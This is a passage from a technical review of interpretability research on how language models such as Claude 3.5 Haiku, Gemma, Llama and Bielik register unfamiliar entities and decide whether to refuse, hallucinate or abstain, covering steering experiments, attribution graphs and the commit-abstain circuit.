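Brzezinka also found a refusal direction at layer 44 by taking the average vector for the obscure and invented athletes the model refused to describe and subtracting the average for those it did describe. The cosine between this direction and the familiarity direction was −0.14, so the two are distinct and nearly perpendicular.

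Pushing away from this late direction (α = −12) cut the refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes from 0.73 to 0.36. Pushing towards it raised the rate by only 0.05 to 0.07, perhaps because refusals were already common. But pushing towards it also had no effect on refusals about famous athletes, where there was plenty of room for an increase. So pushing away from the late direction can suppress a refusal the model would otherwise give, but pushing towards it apparently can't create one on its own.

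This suggests that the model computes familiarity in the middle layers and determines whether to refuse in later ones. The experiment doesn't establish that the familiarity computation affects the refusal decision. One way to check would be to steer familiarity at layer 30 while fixing the vector's component along the refusal direction at layer 44. If steering familiarity then no longer changed refusals, its effect would have to pass through that direction.

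Brzezinka acknowledges several limits to these experiments. They used only 42 athletes per condition, covered no other domain, and tested steering in one model. The directions came from the same athletes used to test them, which may inflate the effects. A direction built from some of the athletes separated the others almost as well (AUROC 0.800 against 0.802), but Brzezinka did not repeat the steering on held-out names. The familiarity direction may also reflect popularity or the form of the names, since it contrasts famous athletes with a combined group of obscure and invented ones. Because the steering acted on every token of the answer, its effect may not come from the model's assessment of the name before answering.

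### Steering at natural strength

The main objection to these steering experiments is that a large push along a direction can change a model's behavior even if the model does not rely on that direction at the values it normally takes. For example, among obscure and invented athletes, Gemma 4's familiarity scores barely predicted refusals, yet steering along the familiarity direction removed every refusal.

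Che and Li tested the objection on the original latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They set the unknown-entity latent to a chosen value only at the last token of the name. A high but natural value, near the 95th percentile of the latent's ordinary activations, raised refusals by only 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2). The extreme value reached in the published steering raised them by 12 percentage points.

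Even the 12 points are far fewer than the 46 that Che and Li found when they steered every token from the name to the end of the prompt. The two experiments used different questions, but the gap suggests that much of the original effect came from changing tokens after the name. The evidence that the latents represent entity recognition comes from how they behave at the name itself.

Another test compared fact recall when a question used a common or a rare name for the same entity, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" or "BFP4F" for a video game. Across 500 such pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual-stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-entity latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The vector at the name therefore carried the information that helped recall,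 but this latent accounted for essentially none of it.

Che and Li then swapped natural values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Let Y be the refusal rate and Δ the normal difference in Y between the two kinds of question. They define

installation = (rise in Y when known entities get the unknown entities' values) / Δ

removal = (fall in Y when unknown entities get the known entities' values) / Δ

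A value of 1 would mean the signal accounts for the whole difference. They also tested a single direction in each model, calculated as the average vector for unknown entities minus the average for known ones. This direction combines everything that differs on average between the two groups.

| Signal | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-entity latent | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-entity latent | 0.05 | 0.20 |
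| Gemma 2 2B, average difference | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average difference | 0.89 | 0.07 |

In Gemma, the normal difference was 27.7 points, so an installation value of 0.12 is a rise of about 3 points. With 148 pairs, none of the four values for individual latents differed significantly from zero. The test could have missed a small effect, but it rules out either latent accounting for most of the difference at the name. Setting a direction to a value it naturally takes can still change behavior. When Che and Li set a separate direction for refusing instructions to its usual value in refused prompts, those refusals rose by 29 points.

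The results for the average differences better support the idea that familiarity affects refusals. In Gemma, giving unknown entities the values of known ones removed 61% of the difference in refusals. In Llama, this removed very little of the difference, which could be because other tokens or layers held the same information and compensated, but giving known entities the values of unknown ones reproduced 89% of it. These directions may still include the form and popularity of the names, so the test can't establish that stored knowledge is responsible for the effect.

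The objection is therefore much stronger against the two published latents than against familiarity signals in general. Even for the latents, a test at one token may understate their role. Che and Li reduced refusals by only 6 points when they removed their instruction-refusal direction at a single token and layer, but by 45 points when they removed it everywhere. The same difference could explain why weight orthogonalization had a large effect on Gemma's knowledge refusals while changing one latent at the name did very little. If so, the latent's direction affects refusals mainly through what the model writes along it at other tokens and layers.

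## The default refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku and its errors

The Gemma and Llama experiments changed a familiarity signal and counted refusals, but they revealed little about the steps in between. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, traces some of those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small chat model from October 2024. It describes a circuit, meaning a set of internal features that act on one another to produce a behaviour, that makes the model refuse by default. Features that promote refusal switch on whenever someone asks a question in a chat, and the model answers when features for a familiar subject suppress them.

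### Attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present in a vector but not how one feature affects another. Anthropic's method instead uses a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLP sublayers using a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write this as

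a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ)·a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

where x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the feature activations and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

The researchers then run the model with the transcoder in place of its MLP sublayers. In a small 18-layer test model, the version with the largest transcoder matched the original's next token on only 50% of prompts. This test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. To correct for the transcoder's errors when studying a single prompt, the researchers add back whatever it missed as an error term, which they can't interpret. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The result matches the original model's output on that prompt exactly, but may compute it by a different mechanism.

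An attribution graph is a map of this computation. Its nodes include the active features and the candidate output tokens, and each edge measures how much one node contributes to another:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature and w(s→t) is the weight connecting it to the target. A source with an activation of 2 and a weight of −1.5 contributes −3, which inhibits the target. Since attention is fixed, the contributions to a feature add up, and the feature activates if the total passes its threshold.

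The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the least influential nodes, and Lindsey and colleagues group similar features by hand. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by strengthening or inhibiting groups of features in Haiku itself. They chose the groups and their labels before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

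### A question about Michael Batkin

The main example is a fictitious person called Michael Batkin. When given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, Haiku continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. But when the researchers asked in a chat for a one-word answer to which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

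In the graph for the first token of this apology, features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards an apology. The "can't answer" features also activate when the Assistant, the character the model plays in a chat, corrects the premise of a question or says it lacks information.

The "can't answer" features get direct input from features that fire on almost any dialogue between a human and the Assistant. This input gives the model a tendency to decline any question, whatever its subject. A group of "unknown name" features strengthens that tendency. The tokens of Batkin's name activate these features, and so does a general feature for first names. The "unknown name" features also appear to be on by default, which would mean that the model treats a name as unfamiliar unless something else in the network overrides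 this.

The pickleball answer fits this account, because the same model made up an answer once the chat formatting was removed. Another case study in the paper is also consistent with it. When the researchers inhibited the dialogue features on a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, Haiku gave a warning instead of its stock refusal. However, removing the formatting changes much more than one connection, and the bleach request concerns harm, not missing knowledge. A more direct test would inhibit only the dialogue features while the model reads the question about Batkin.

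### Michael Jordan and the interventions

If the features that promote refusal are on by default, something must turn them off when the model knows the answer. The researchers asked the same question about Michael Jordan, and Haiku answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" and "unknown name" features were weakly active or inactive. In the graph, features specific to Jordan inhibited them, as did a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features. This group activates when a user asks the Assistant about people or things it probably knows about, and on this prompt the Jordan features activated it.

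The total input to a "can't answer" feature is therefore roughly

dialogue + unknown name − known answer − features for the particular person

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the dialogue contributes 3 and the feature's threshold is zero. For Batkin, the "unknown name" features add 2, and the total of 5 switches the feature on. For Jordan, they add nothing, the "known answer" features subtract 4, and the Jordan features subtract 2. The total is −3, so the feature stays off and the model can answer.

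The researchers tested this by changing one group of features at a time. The table gives the results from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Each strength is a multiple of the group's ordinary activation, and a negative strength inhibits the group.

| Question about | Group changed | Strength | Most likely start of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | – | refusal 99.7% |
| Batkin | known answer | +5 | Chess 51%, Tennis 14%, refusal 9% |
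| Batkin | can't answer | −10 | Chess 39%, Tennis 11.5% |
| Batkin | unknown name | −20 | Chess 88% |
| Jordan | none | – | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | known answer | −20 | words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" 91% |
| Jordan | can't answer | +20 | refusal 54%, Basketball 34% |
| Jordan | unknown name | +20 | Basketball 99% |

Most of the changes had the predicted effect. Before any intervention on the Batkin question, a refusal was about 10,000 times as likely as "Chess". With the "known answer" features at +5, "Chess" was nearly six times as likely as a refusal, so the difference between the two logits had shifted by about 11.

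This account would also explain the choice of chess. The answer "Basketball" is supported by features specific to Jordan and by a more general tendency to name some sport, while Batkin has only the general tendency. Suppressing the refusal therefore lets the model answer without supplying any fact about him, much as strengthening one direction in Gemma 2 produced a birth date for Wilson Brown.

The last row of the table is the exception. Raising the "unknown name" features to 20 times their ordinary activation did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and stronger steering broke the model before it produced a refusal. Yet inhibiting the same features had removed the refusal for Batkin. The Jordan and "known answer" features may inhibit the "can't answer" features so strongly that the extra input still leaves them below their threshold. Alternatively, the "unknown name" label may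 be partly wrong, since these features fire consistently on last names and the researchers identified them as "unknown name" features only from their place in the circuit. Strengthening the "unknown name" features while moderately inhibiting the "known answer" features would help decide between these explanations. If the first is right, the combination should produce a refusal even when neither change does so alone.

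A more general weakness is that Lindsey and colleagues had to steer the features far above their natural activations to get interesting effects. They acknowledge this and conclude that the circuit is only part of the explanation. A natural test would set the "known answer" features on the Batkin question to the level they reach for Jordan. This test matters because, in Che and Li's experiments on Gemma, a latent that changed refusals under extreme steering had almost no effect at a high but natural value.

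The effects on the other features in the circuit are weaker evidence than the effects on the answers. For example, the "can't answer" features fell to about a third of their original level with the "known answer" features at +5. But the researchers' procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer follow from the graph by construction. The model's output doesn't have this problem, and the researchers consider it the most important check.

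### The Karpathy error

The circuit also offers an explanation for a hallucination that occurs without any intervention. When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". This is a famous paper in his field, deep learning, but he did not write it. The paper was a plausible guess once the model had started to answer, but it is harder to explain why the model didn't decline.

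For comparison, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tests the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the paper. Haiku apologized and replied that it could not confidently name a specific paper. The circuit was much like the one for Batkin, with dialogue features and two apparent "unknown name" features activating the "can't answer" group. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active.

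When the researchers strengthened those "known answer" features, Haiku's refusal weakened in stages. At +5, Haiku described Batson as a researcher with several papers but still would not name one. At +15, it called him an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", a work about ethical decision-making in business. As with Batkin, the intervention made the model more likely to answer, but the answer was still false.

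For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active without steering, although much more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited these "known" features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku declined to name a paper. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, and that this suppressed the refusal even though Haiku did not know the answer.

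This explanation may be incomplete, because Haiku did know about at least one of Karpathy's papers. In one of the published completions, it first named the ImageNet paper, then added that other people were its main authors and named "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. The original mistake may therefore be partly a failure to retrieve the right paper first, which makes it harder to label the question as one whose answer the model doesn't know.

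When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features, Haiku declined to name a paper without more context, but it still recognised Karpathy and said he had written many influential papers in deep learning. This suggests that these features have more to do with the decision to answer than with the facts themselves.

The strength of the "known answer" features also can't fully explain why the model answered about Karpathy but declined to answer about Batkin. These features appear to have reached only about 5% of their Jordan level for Karpathy, but 28% for Batkin. If the values are comparable, something else must have helped suppress the refusal for Karpathy. Features specific to him are an obvious candidate, since features specific to Jordan directly inhibit the "can't answer" group.

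### A guess based on the entity

The Karpathy case suggests that the circuit partly uses familiarity with an entity as a proxy for knowing the answer. This often works because a model that has learned a lot about someone is more likely to know any particular fact about that person. Bielik 11B likewise answered more accurately about more popular entities. But the proxy will fail when the model recognizes the person but doesn't know the fact. It could also fail when a model has learned one fact about an obscure person but declines to give it because the name is unfamiliar.

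Lindsey and colleagues write that this circuit could underlie a simple form of metacognition, or the model's knowledge of aspects of its own knowledge. But they find it unclear whether the circuit, beyond distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar entities, reflects any deeper awareness or just a plausible guess about what the model is likely to know. They conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated circuits of this kind.

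Comparing different people can't show whether the "known answer" features track the entity or the availability of a particular answer, because both change. A better experiment would keep the person fixed and vary the question. For example, researchers could ask Haiku which sport Michael Jordan played and then ask for the name of his first schoolteacher. If the features stayed equally active for both questions, they would be tracking the entity, and their name would be misleading. If they were less active for the question about the teacher, they would be at least partly sensitive to the particular fact.

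Lindsey returned to the circuit in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies whether Claude models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey notes that the mechanism for recognising an entity appears to be separate from those that retrieve information about it, so a model can answer a question about its own knowledge without examining what it has retrieved. Lindsey calls this self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access to the model's current internal states. On this reading, Haiku's decision to answer about Karpathy is like that of someone who agrees to take a history quiz, before seeing the questions, because they are usually good at history.

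### Comparison with the Gemma findings

Lindsey and colleagues present their results as support for those of Ferrando's team, and the two studies agree on the main points. Both found separate features for known and unknown entities, although they used different tools on different models. Both could make a model invent an answer about an unfamiliar person by strengthening "known" features, but both used interventions far stronger than the features' natural activity.

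The default is a new finding. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-entity latent fires on unfamiliar names. A latent that was on for every name until recognition switched it off would do the same, so their results are compatible with a default but don't establish one. Gemma 2 2B's results on songs released after its training cutoff are some evidence against a default, because the latent failed to fire on nearly half of the titles. A latent that was on by default should have fired on nearly all of them, unless many of the titles looked familiar for other reasons. Song titles are also quite different from personal names, so the default in Haiku may apply mainly to people.

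Haiku's circuit also separates familiarity with a name from the decision to answer. The Gemma 2 latents existed before chat training and respond at the name itself. Haiku's "can't answer" features respond when the Assistant declines or objects, so chat training probably shaped them. Brzezinka found separate familiarity and refusal directions in Gemma 4, which suggests a similar division.

The effects of steering are harder to reconcile. In Haiku, steering the "known answer" features had a strong effect, while steering the "unknown name" features didn't change the response to the question about Jordan. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent had by far the larger effect. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference, since the main Gemma experiment used unknown entities and had no equivalent of the Jordan question. But in Llama 3.1 8B, steering the unknown-entity latent did increase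 refusals on questions about known entities. The features in the two studies probably don't correspond one to one, despite their similar labels.

Each method can also miss what the other finds. In Gemma, the latents changed how strongly attention heads in later layers attended to the entity's name. Attribution graphs keep the attention patterns fixed, so they show what information attention moves but not why it moves from one token rather than another. A similar effect on attention could exist in Haiku without appearing in the graphs. Ferrando and colleagues did not trace the connections between their latents and any refusal features, so a circuit like Haiku's could exist in Gemma.

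The evidence from Haiku is also much narrower than that of Ferrando and colleagues, who measured their latents on thousands of entities. The Haiku case studies show in detail how the features act on questions about four people, but don't report how often the features fire correctly on other names. They are good evidence that such a circuit can operate in a commercial model, but much weaker evidence of how often it determines the model's behavior.

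### Later work on the circuit

Haiku's parameters are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the original experiments. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software that produces attribution graphs for open-weight models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, later reported that several teams had implemented the method and reproduced many of the original paper's findings. For example, the graphs showed that Gemma 2 2B used an intermediate "Texas" step to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. This result supports the method but does not test the refusal circuit.

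The group also warns that an attribution graph describes only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Likewise, a graph for Michael Batkin can't establish a rule for unfamiliar names. Someone testing the default in an open model would need graphs for many names, including obscure real people and plausible invented names, followed by interventions at natural strength.

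*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a circuit with a similar structure in Gemma 3 27B. Researchers added the direction for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. "Gate" features promote the answer "No" by default. When the added direction activates certain earlier features, these suppress the gates and the model can answer "Yes". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, much as recognising an entity appears to be separate from retrieving facts about it.

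The default "No" seems to develop after pretraining. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, false claims fell to nearly zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The experiment used injected concepts instead of unfamiliar names, so it parallels the Haiku finding but doesn't replicate it. Testing the same OLMo versions on unfamiliar names could show when a default refusal about unknown entities appears.

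Chat models probably don't all have a strong default of this kind. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama model refused 62.9% of the questions in PopQA, while a Qwen model refused only 1.7%. Qwen could still have a default refusal that almost any question suppresses, because refusal rates don't reveal the circuits behind them. The Llama model's internal vectors held information about more than refusal. A probe on these vectors predicted whether the model would fail to answer correctly, and beat the best prediction from the question's text by 24.94 percentage points. With refusals left out, the advantage was still 20.76 points, so most of it came from separating right answers from wrong ones among the questions the model tried to answer.

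## Why models answer when they register that an entity is unfamiliar

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline questions about unfamiliar people unless other features suppress the refusal. Many open-weight models almost never decline, even though researchers can tell from their internal vectors that a name is unfamiliar. Such a model will write a confident biography of an athlete who doesn't exist. This signal of unfamiliarity may not affect these models' answers, may be too weak or arrive too late, or may be only one of several things that determine whether a model refuses.

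### Refusals in four model families

Brzezinka counted refusals in the largest model tested from each of four families. Each model gave five answers about each of 320 entities, 240 real and 80 invented.

| Model | Refusals about real entities (of 1,200) | Refusals about invented entities (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0 | 0 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 533 | 246 |

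Probes separated real from invented names in all four models, so the three that never refused also carried the signal. Refusing would often have been warranted, because Bielik gave mostly wrong answers for 84% of the 320 real and invented entities, PLLuM for 92% and Qwen3 for 98%.

These counts rely on a list of Polish refusal phrases, which could miss refusals with unusual wording. As a check, Claude Opus 4.8 sorted all 4,800 answers about real entities into refusals, correct answers and incorrect answers. It found 543 refusals, 542 of them from Gemma.

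Similarly, in the earlier study of Bielik, the four Bielik models refused twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about athletes. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* acknowledges that its request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals. But Gemma 4 12B still refused under the same prompt, all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones. Nobody has tested Bielik without the one-sentence instruction, or with an invitation to say when it is unsure.

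The smaller Gemma 4 model never refused all five times for any athlete. Yet probes separated famous from obscure real entities equally well in both sizes, with an average AUROC of 0.94, so a weaker signal probably doesn't explain why the smaller model refused less. However, counting only athletes for whom the model refused all five times would miss any for whom it refused just once or twice.

Gemma 4 12B's refusals also depended heavily on the type of entity. It refused 64% of the time for real writers, 58% for athletes and 52% for musicians, but only 3% for cities. The signal can't easily explain this, since measures of concentration separated famous from invented names well for both cities and writers. Brzezinka attributes the difference to a policy of caution about biographies. The questions may also have contributed, because a model can truthfully answer "What is X?" with "a village in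 Poland", but "Who is X?" has no such safe answer. Asking for a town's population and a writer's year of birth would be a fairer comparison.

Brzezinka concludes that the three other families have the information they need to refuse but lack a policy that uses it. PLLuM fits this account well, because its additional training on Polish text made the familiarity signal more graded without producing any refusals. However, zero refusals could mean either that a model has no tendency to refuse or that it has one that a stronger tendency to answer always overrides.

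### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how these two tendencies compete. They examined the moment just before a model writes the first token of its response, when every token in its vocabulary has a logit. They listed 17 tokens that typically begin a refusal, including "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. For a question x, the commit-abstain margin is

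Δ(x) = highest logit of an answering token − highest logit of an abstaining token

If "Yes" has a logit of 14 and "Unfortunately" has 11, the margin is +3 and the model starts to answer. The sign of the margin matched the model's full response in 97.6% of cases. In most of the exceptions, the model started to answer and then changed course.

The researchers could divide this margin among the model's components, because the final residual-stream vector is a sum of what every attention head and MLP sublayer has added. If they hold the last normalisation fixed,

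Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ v_k(x), with v_k(x) = d(x)·c_k(x)

Here c_k is the output of component k, d is the difference between the output weights of the two leading tokens, and κ collects the few remaining terms. A positive v_k favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining. In one example, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, which the benchmark treats as an open research question. The model answered yes with a margin of +7.94, and the MLP sublayer in layer 19 alone contributed +8.27.

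The study covered ten chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families, and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The table shows how often the margin favoured the wrong response, averaged over the ten models.

| Benchmark | Why some questions have no answer | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | No answer is known, as with unsolved problems or future events | 33% | 24% |
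| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage provided does not contain the answer | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | A document needed for the answer is missing | 10% | 42% |
| All three | | 27% | 29% |

Overall, the models answered between 11% (Qwen 3.5 9B) and 41% (Gemma 3 4B) of the unanswerable questions. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. The models declined answerable questions about as often as they answered unanswerable ones, so a general bias towards answering can't explain all their errors.

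### Finding the components

To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate head and MLP sublayer a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They froze the model's weights and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they continued training in two runs, one with added pressure to close every gate and the other with added pressure to open them. An irrelevant component's gate closes in the first run and opens in the second. The researchers call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed under pressure to open.

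These two groups form the commit-abstain circuit, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's components, with a median of 5.2%. The researchers considered only 72 to 87 candidates per model, which could have made the circuit look too small. When they considered four times as many in three of the models, they found at most two more components of either kind.

Through about the first 80% of the layers, the running total of the contributions increasingly favoured answering, whether or not the model eventually answered. On unanswerable questions that the model correctly declined, the total then fell sharply below zero. On those it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to prevent an answer. Components that promoted answering also tended to be in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude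 that models answer because commitment builds up early and the correction comes late and is often too small.

The model may register the problem before the margin falls, because the margin counts only what a component contributes directly to the two leading output tokens. A middle layer could register that a question has no answer and encode this in a form that only later layers convert into "Unfortunately". The middle layer's own contribution to the margin would then be close to zero. Gemma 4 may work this way, since steering familiarity at layer 30 changed its refusals, while the separate refusal direction came from layer 44.

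The names of the two groups are also misleading. The gates depend on whether a component raises the margin more on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not on whether it favours answering. Suppose a component adds −0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and −1.5 on unanswerable ones. It favours abstaining, most strongly when the model should abstain, but training would keep its gate open, so the method would call it commitment-promoting. Nguyen and colleagues give the opposite example, a component that adds +0.3 and +1.5 and counts as abstention-promoting.

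This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effect from what their name suggests. The model switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%. Removing the abstention-promoting components gave averages of 17.1% and 7.8%, which is the expected direction, but without Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, both averages are about 9%.

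Amplifying the components had effects that better matched their names. When the researchers amplified abstention-promoting components by up to three times, the share of unanswerable questions answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%. When they amplified commitment-promoting components, the share of answerable questions refused fell from 32.0% to 21.0%.

Nguyen and colleagues also amplified components by up to 1,000 times. Amplifying the components that promote commitment nearly eliminated wrongful refusals, while amplifying those that promote abstention could not eliminate wrongful answers. They take this as evidence that the abstention signal is intrinsically weaker. But amplification this extreme outweighs everything else in the residual stream and could make almost any token the most likely one. Since all but 17 tokens count as answers, a model that produced nonsense would usually be counted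 as answering.

The experiments are good evidence that a small set of components strongly affects the margin, but weaker evidence that models answer because the correction comes too late.

### What a trained policy gains

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question was answerable. This prediction gave the right choice between answering and abstaining for 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. The network can do better because it takes each contribution as a separate input. In the multiple sclerosis example, its prediction correctly favored abstaining despite the large contribution from layer 19.

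Most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals, which the policy reduced much more than invented answers. The model refused 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32.0%. Since the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the reported accuracy implies that the share of unanswerable questions the model answered fell only from about 30% to about 25%.

The choice of components mattered, because a network that read the same number of random components from outside the circuit scored only 69.4%. But HaMI, an existing detector that reads the model's full hidden vectors, reached 79.2%, so the useful information is not confined to the circuit. The network that read the circuit was also trained on labelled examples from the same benchmarks, while the margin did not use labelled examples. On two benchmarks outside its training data, the network's average advantage over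 the margin was smaller, at 6.9 points.

This bears only indirectly on unknown entities. The question of where Leo Barnhorst was born has an answer, even if a particular model never learned it, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions. Questions about invented people rest on a false premise, which makes them somewhat closer to what the team studied, but none of the three benchmarks focuses on such questions. KUQ at least makes models rely on what they learned in training, but its unanswerable questions may be recognisable from their subject or wording, as Wagner found for SelfAware.

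### Answerability and abstention in Llama 3.1 8B

In the experiments by Ferrando and colleagues, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B refused most questions about unknown entities. But in an informal experiment with the SelfAware dataset, the same model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. It declined 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost useless for telling which questions were answerable.

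The model's internal vectors nevertheless distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions. At layer 15, a probe at the end of the prompt did this with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, which is the average of its accuracy on each kind of question. Whether the model would correctly abstain was much harder to predict from the vectors, and a probe for it did not exceed 74.1% at any layer.

In the experiment, the vectors averaged −1.82 for the unanswerable questions that the model answered and −1.47 for those it declined. Lower values mean less answerable, so if the model had answered because the signal was too weak, the questions it answered should have had the higher average. The two groups overlapped heavily, so this is better evidence against a weak signal than for any real tendency to answer the least answerable questions.

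The experiment has several weaknesses. A small language model classified the responses, and the only check was a manual reading of 15 examples. The probe may have relied on vocabulary, which differs between SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions. Many of the unanswerable questions invite an opinion, and a model that discusses a philosophical question is not necessarily hallucinating.

### Confidence in the answer

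Internal signals other than familiarity with a name are also relevant to refusal. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate "unknown" latent in a chat model, which they measured just before the answer instead of at the entity's name. It distinguished questions the model would answer incorrectly from those it would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.732. Even if the model used this latent to decide when to refuse, it would still give many wrong answers.

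Confidence in a particular answer could matter more. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use it to decide when to abstain. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. At first the models had to choose one of the four. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer, after calibrating it on other questions, and separately asked each model to rate its confidence in words. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They modelled the probability of abstaining as

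P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C·confidence + β_D·difficulty)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and difficulty reflects how often GPT-4o got the question right over repeated runs. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the expression in brackets is zero. Leaving difficulty aside, invented values of β₀ = 3 and β_C = −6 would put this threshold at a confidence of 0.5. The model would then abstain about 65% of the time at a confidence of 0.4, but only about 23% of the time at 0.7.

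Confidence affected abstention roughly ten times as much as the other factors the researchers tested, including how easily a search could find relevant information and what the question was about. The confidence ratings that the models gave in words also helped predict abstention, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities, although the ratings were worse than the probabilities at distinguishing right from wrong answers. When the researchers told the models to abstain below a stated level of confidence and varied that level, the models' behaviour changed accordingly.

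Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 27B towards higher or lower confidence, which made it abstain less or more often, respectively. The steering vectors were only 1.5% to 6% as long as the residual-stream vector, so the experiment largely avoids the main objection to the much stronger steering in Gemma 2. But the researchers built the steering direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with questions where that preference was weaker. The direction may therefore have included a tendency to abstain as well as low confidence, which would make its effect on abstention less surprising.

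The researchers also encouraged abstention in the prompt, warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer among the four. Llama 3.1 70B still abstained only 4% of the time, so they left it out of their analysis. The results therefore show that confidence affects abstention in models that abstain fairly often when invited to, but they don't explain why Bielik never refuses.

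A model could answer a question about an entity it registers as unfamiliar because it is confident in a guess. If someone asks for the nationality of an obscure footballer with a Portuguese name, "Brazilian" may be a good guess, and the model could be fairly confident in it without having learned anything about him. His date of birth is much harder to guess. A model that relied mainly on confidence might answer the first question and decline the second, even though the footballer is equally unfamiliar in both.

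### Comparing the explanations

Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 most plausibly answer questions about unfamiliar entities because they lack a trained refusal policy. Probes can detect the unfamiliarity inside these models, yet the models don't refuse, and their answers are mostly wrong. The simplest test would be to tell them that they may say they don't know. If they then declined mainly for unfamiliar names, that would show that they can already use the signal and that the original prompt was part of the reason they answered.

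A stronger test would be to train Bielik to decline questions about a few hundred invented athletes, while training it as usual on famous ones, and then ask it about writers and cities. If it declined questions about unfamiliar writers and cities but still answered questions about famous ones, a general familiarity signal was probably available before this training. If it declined only questions about athletes, it would have learned something narrower.

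Steering could help distinguish a missing refusal policy from a weak unfamiliarity signal, but Brzezinka has not tried it on the models that never refuse. If a moderate push towards "unfamiliar" made Bielik refuse in coherent sentences, Bielik would already have some route from familiarity to refusal, and the signal would normally be too weak to activate it. If no such push worked, but steering along a direction in later layers did produce refusals, Bielik would more likely lack a connection between the familiarity signal and refusal.

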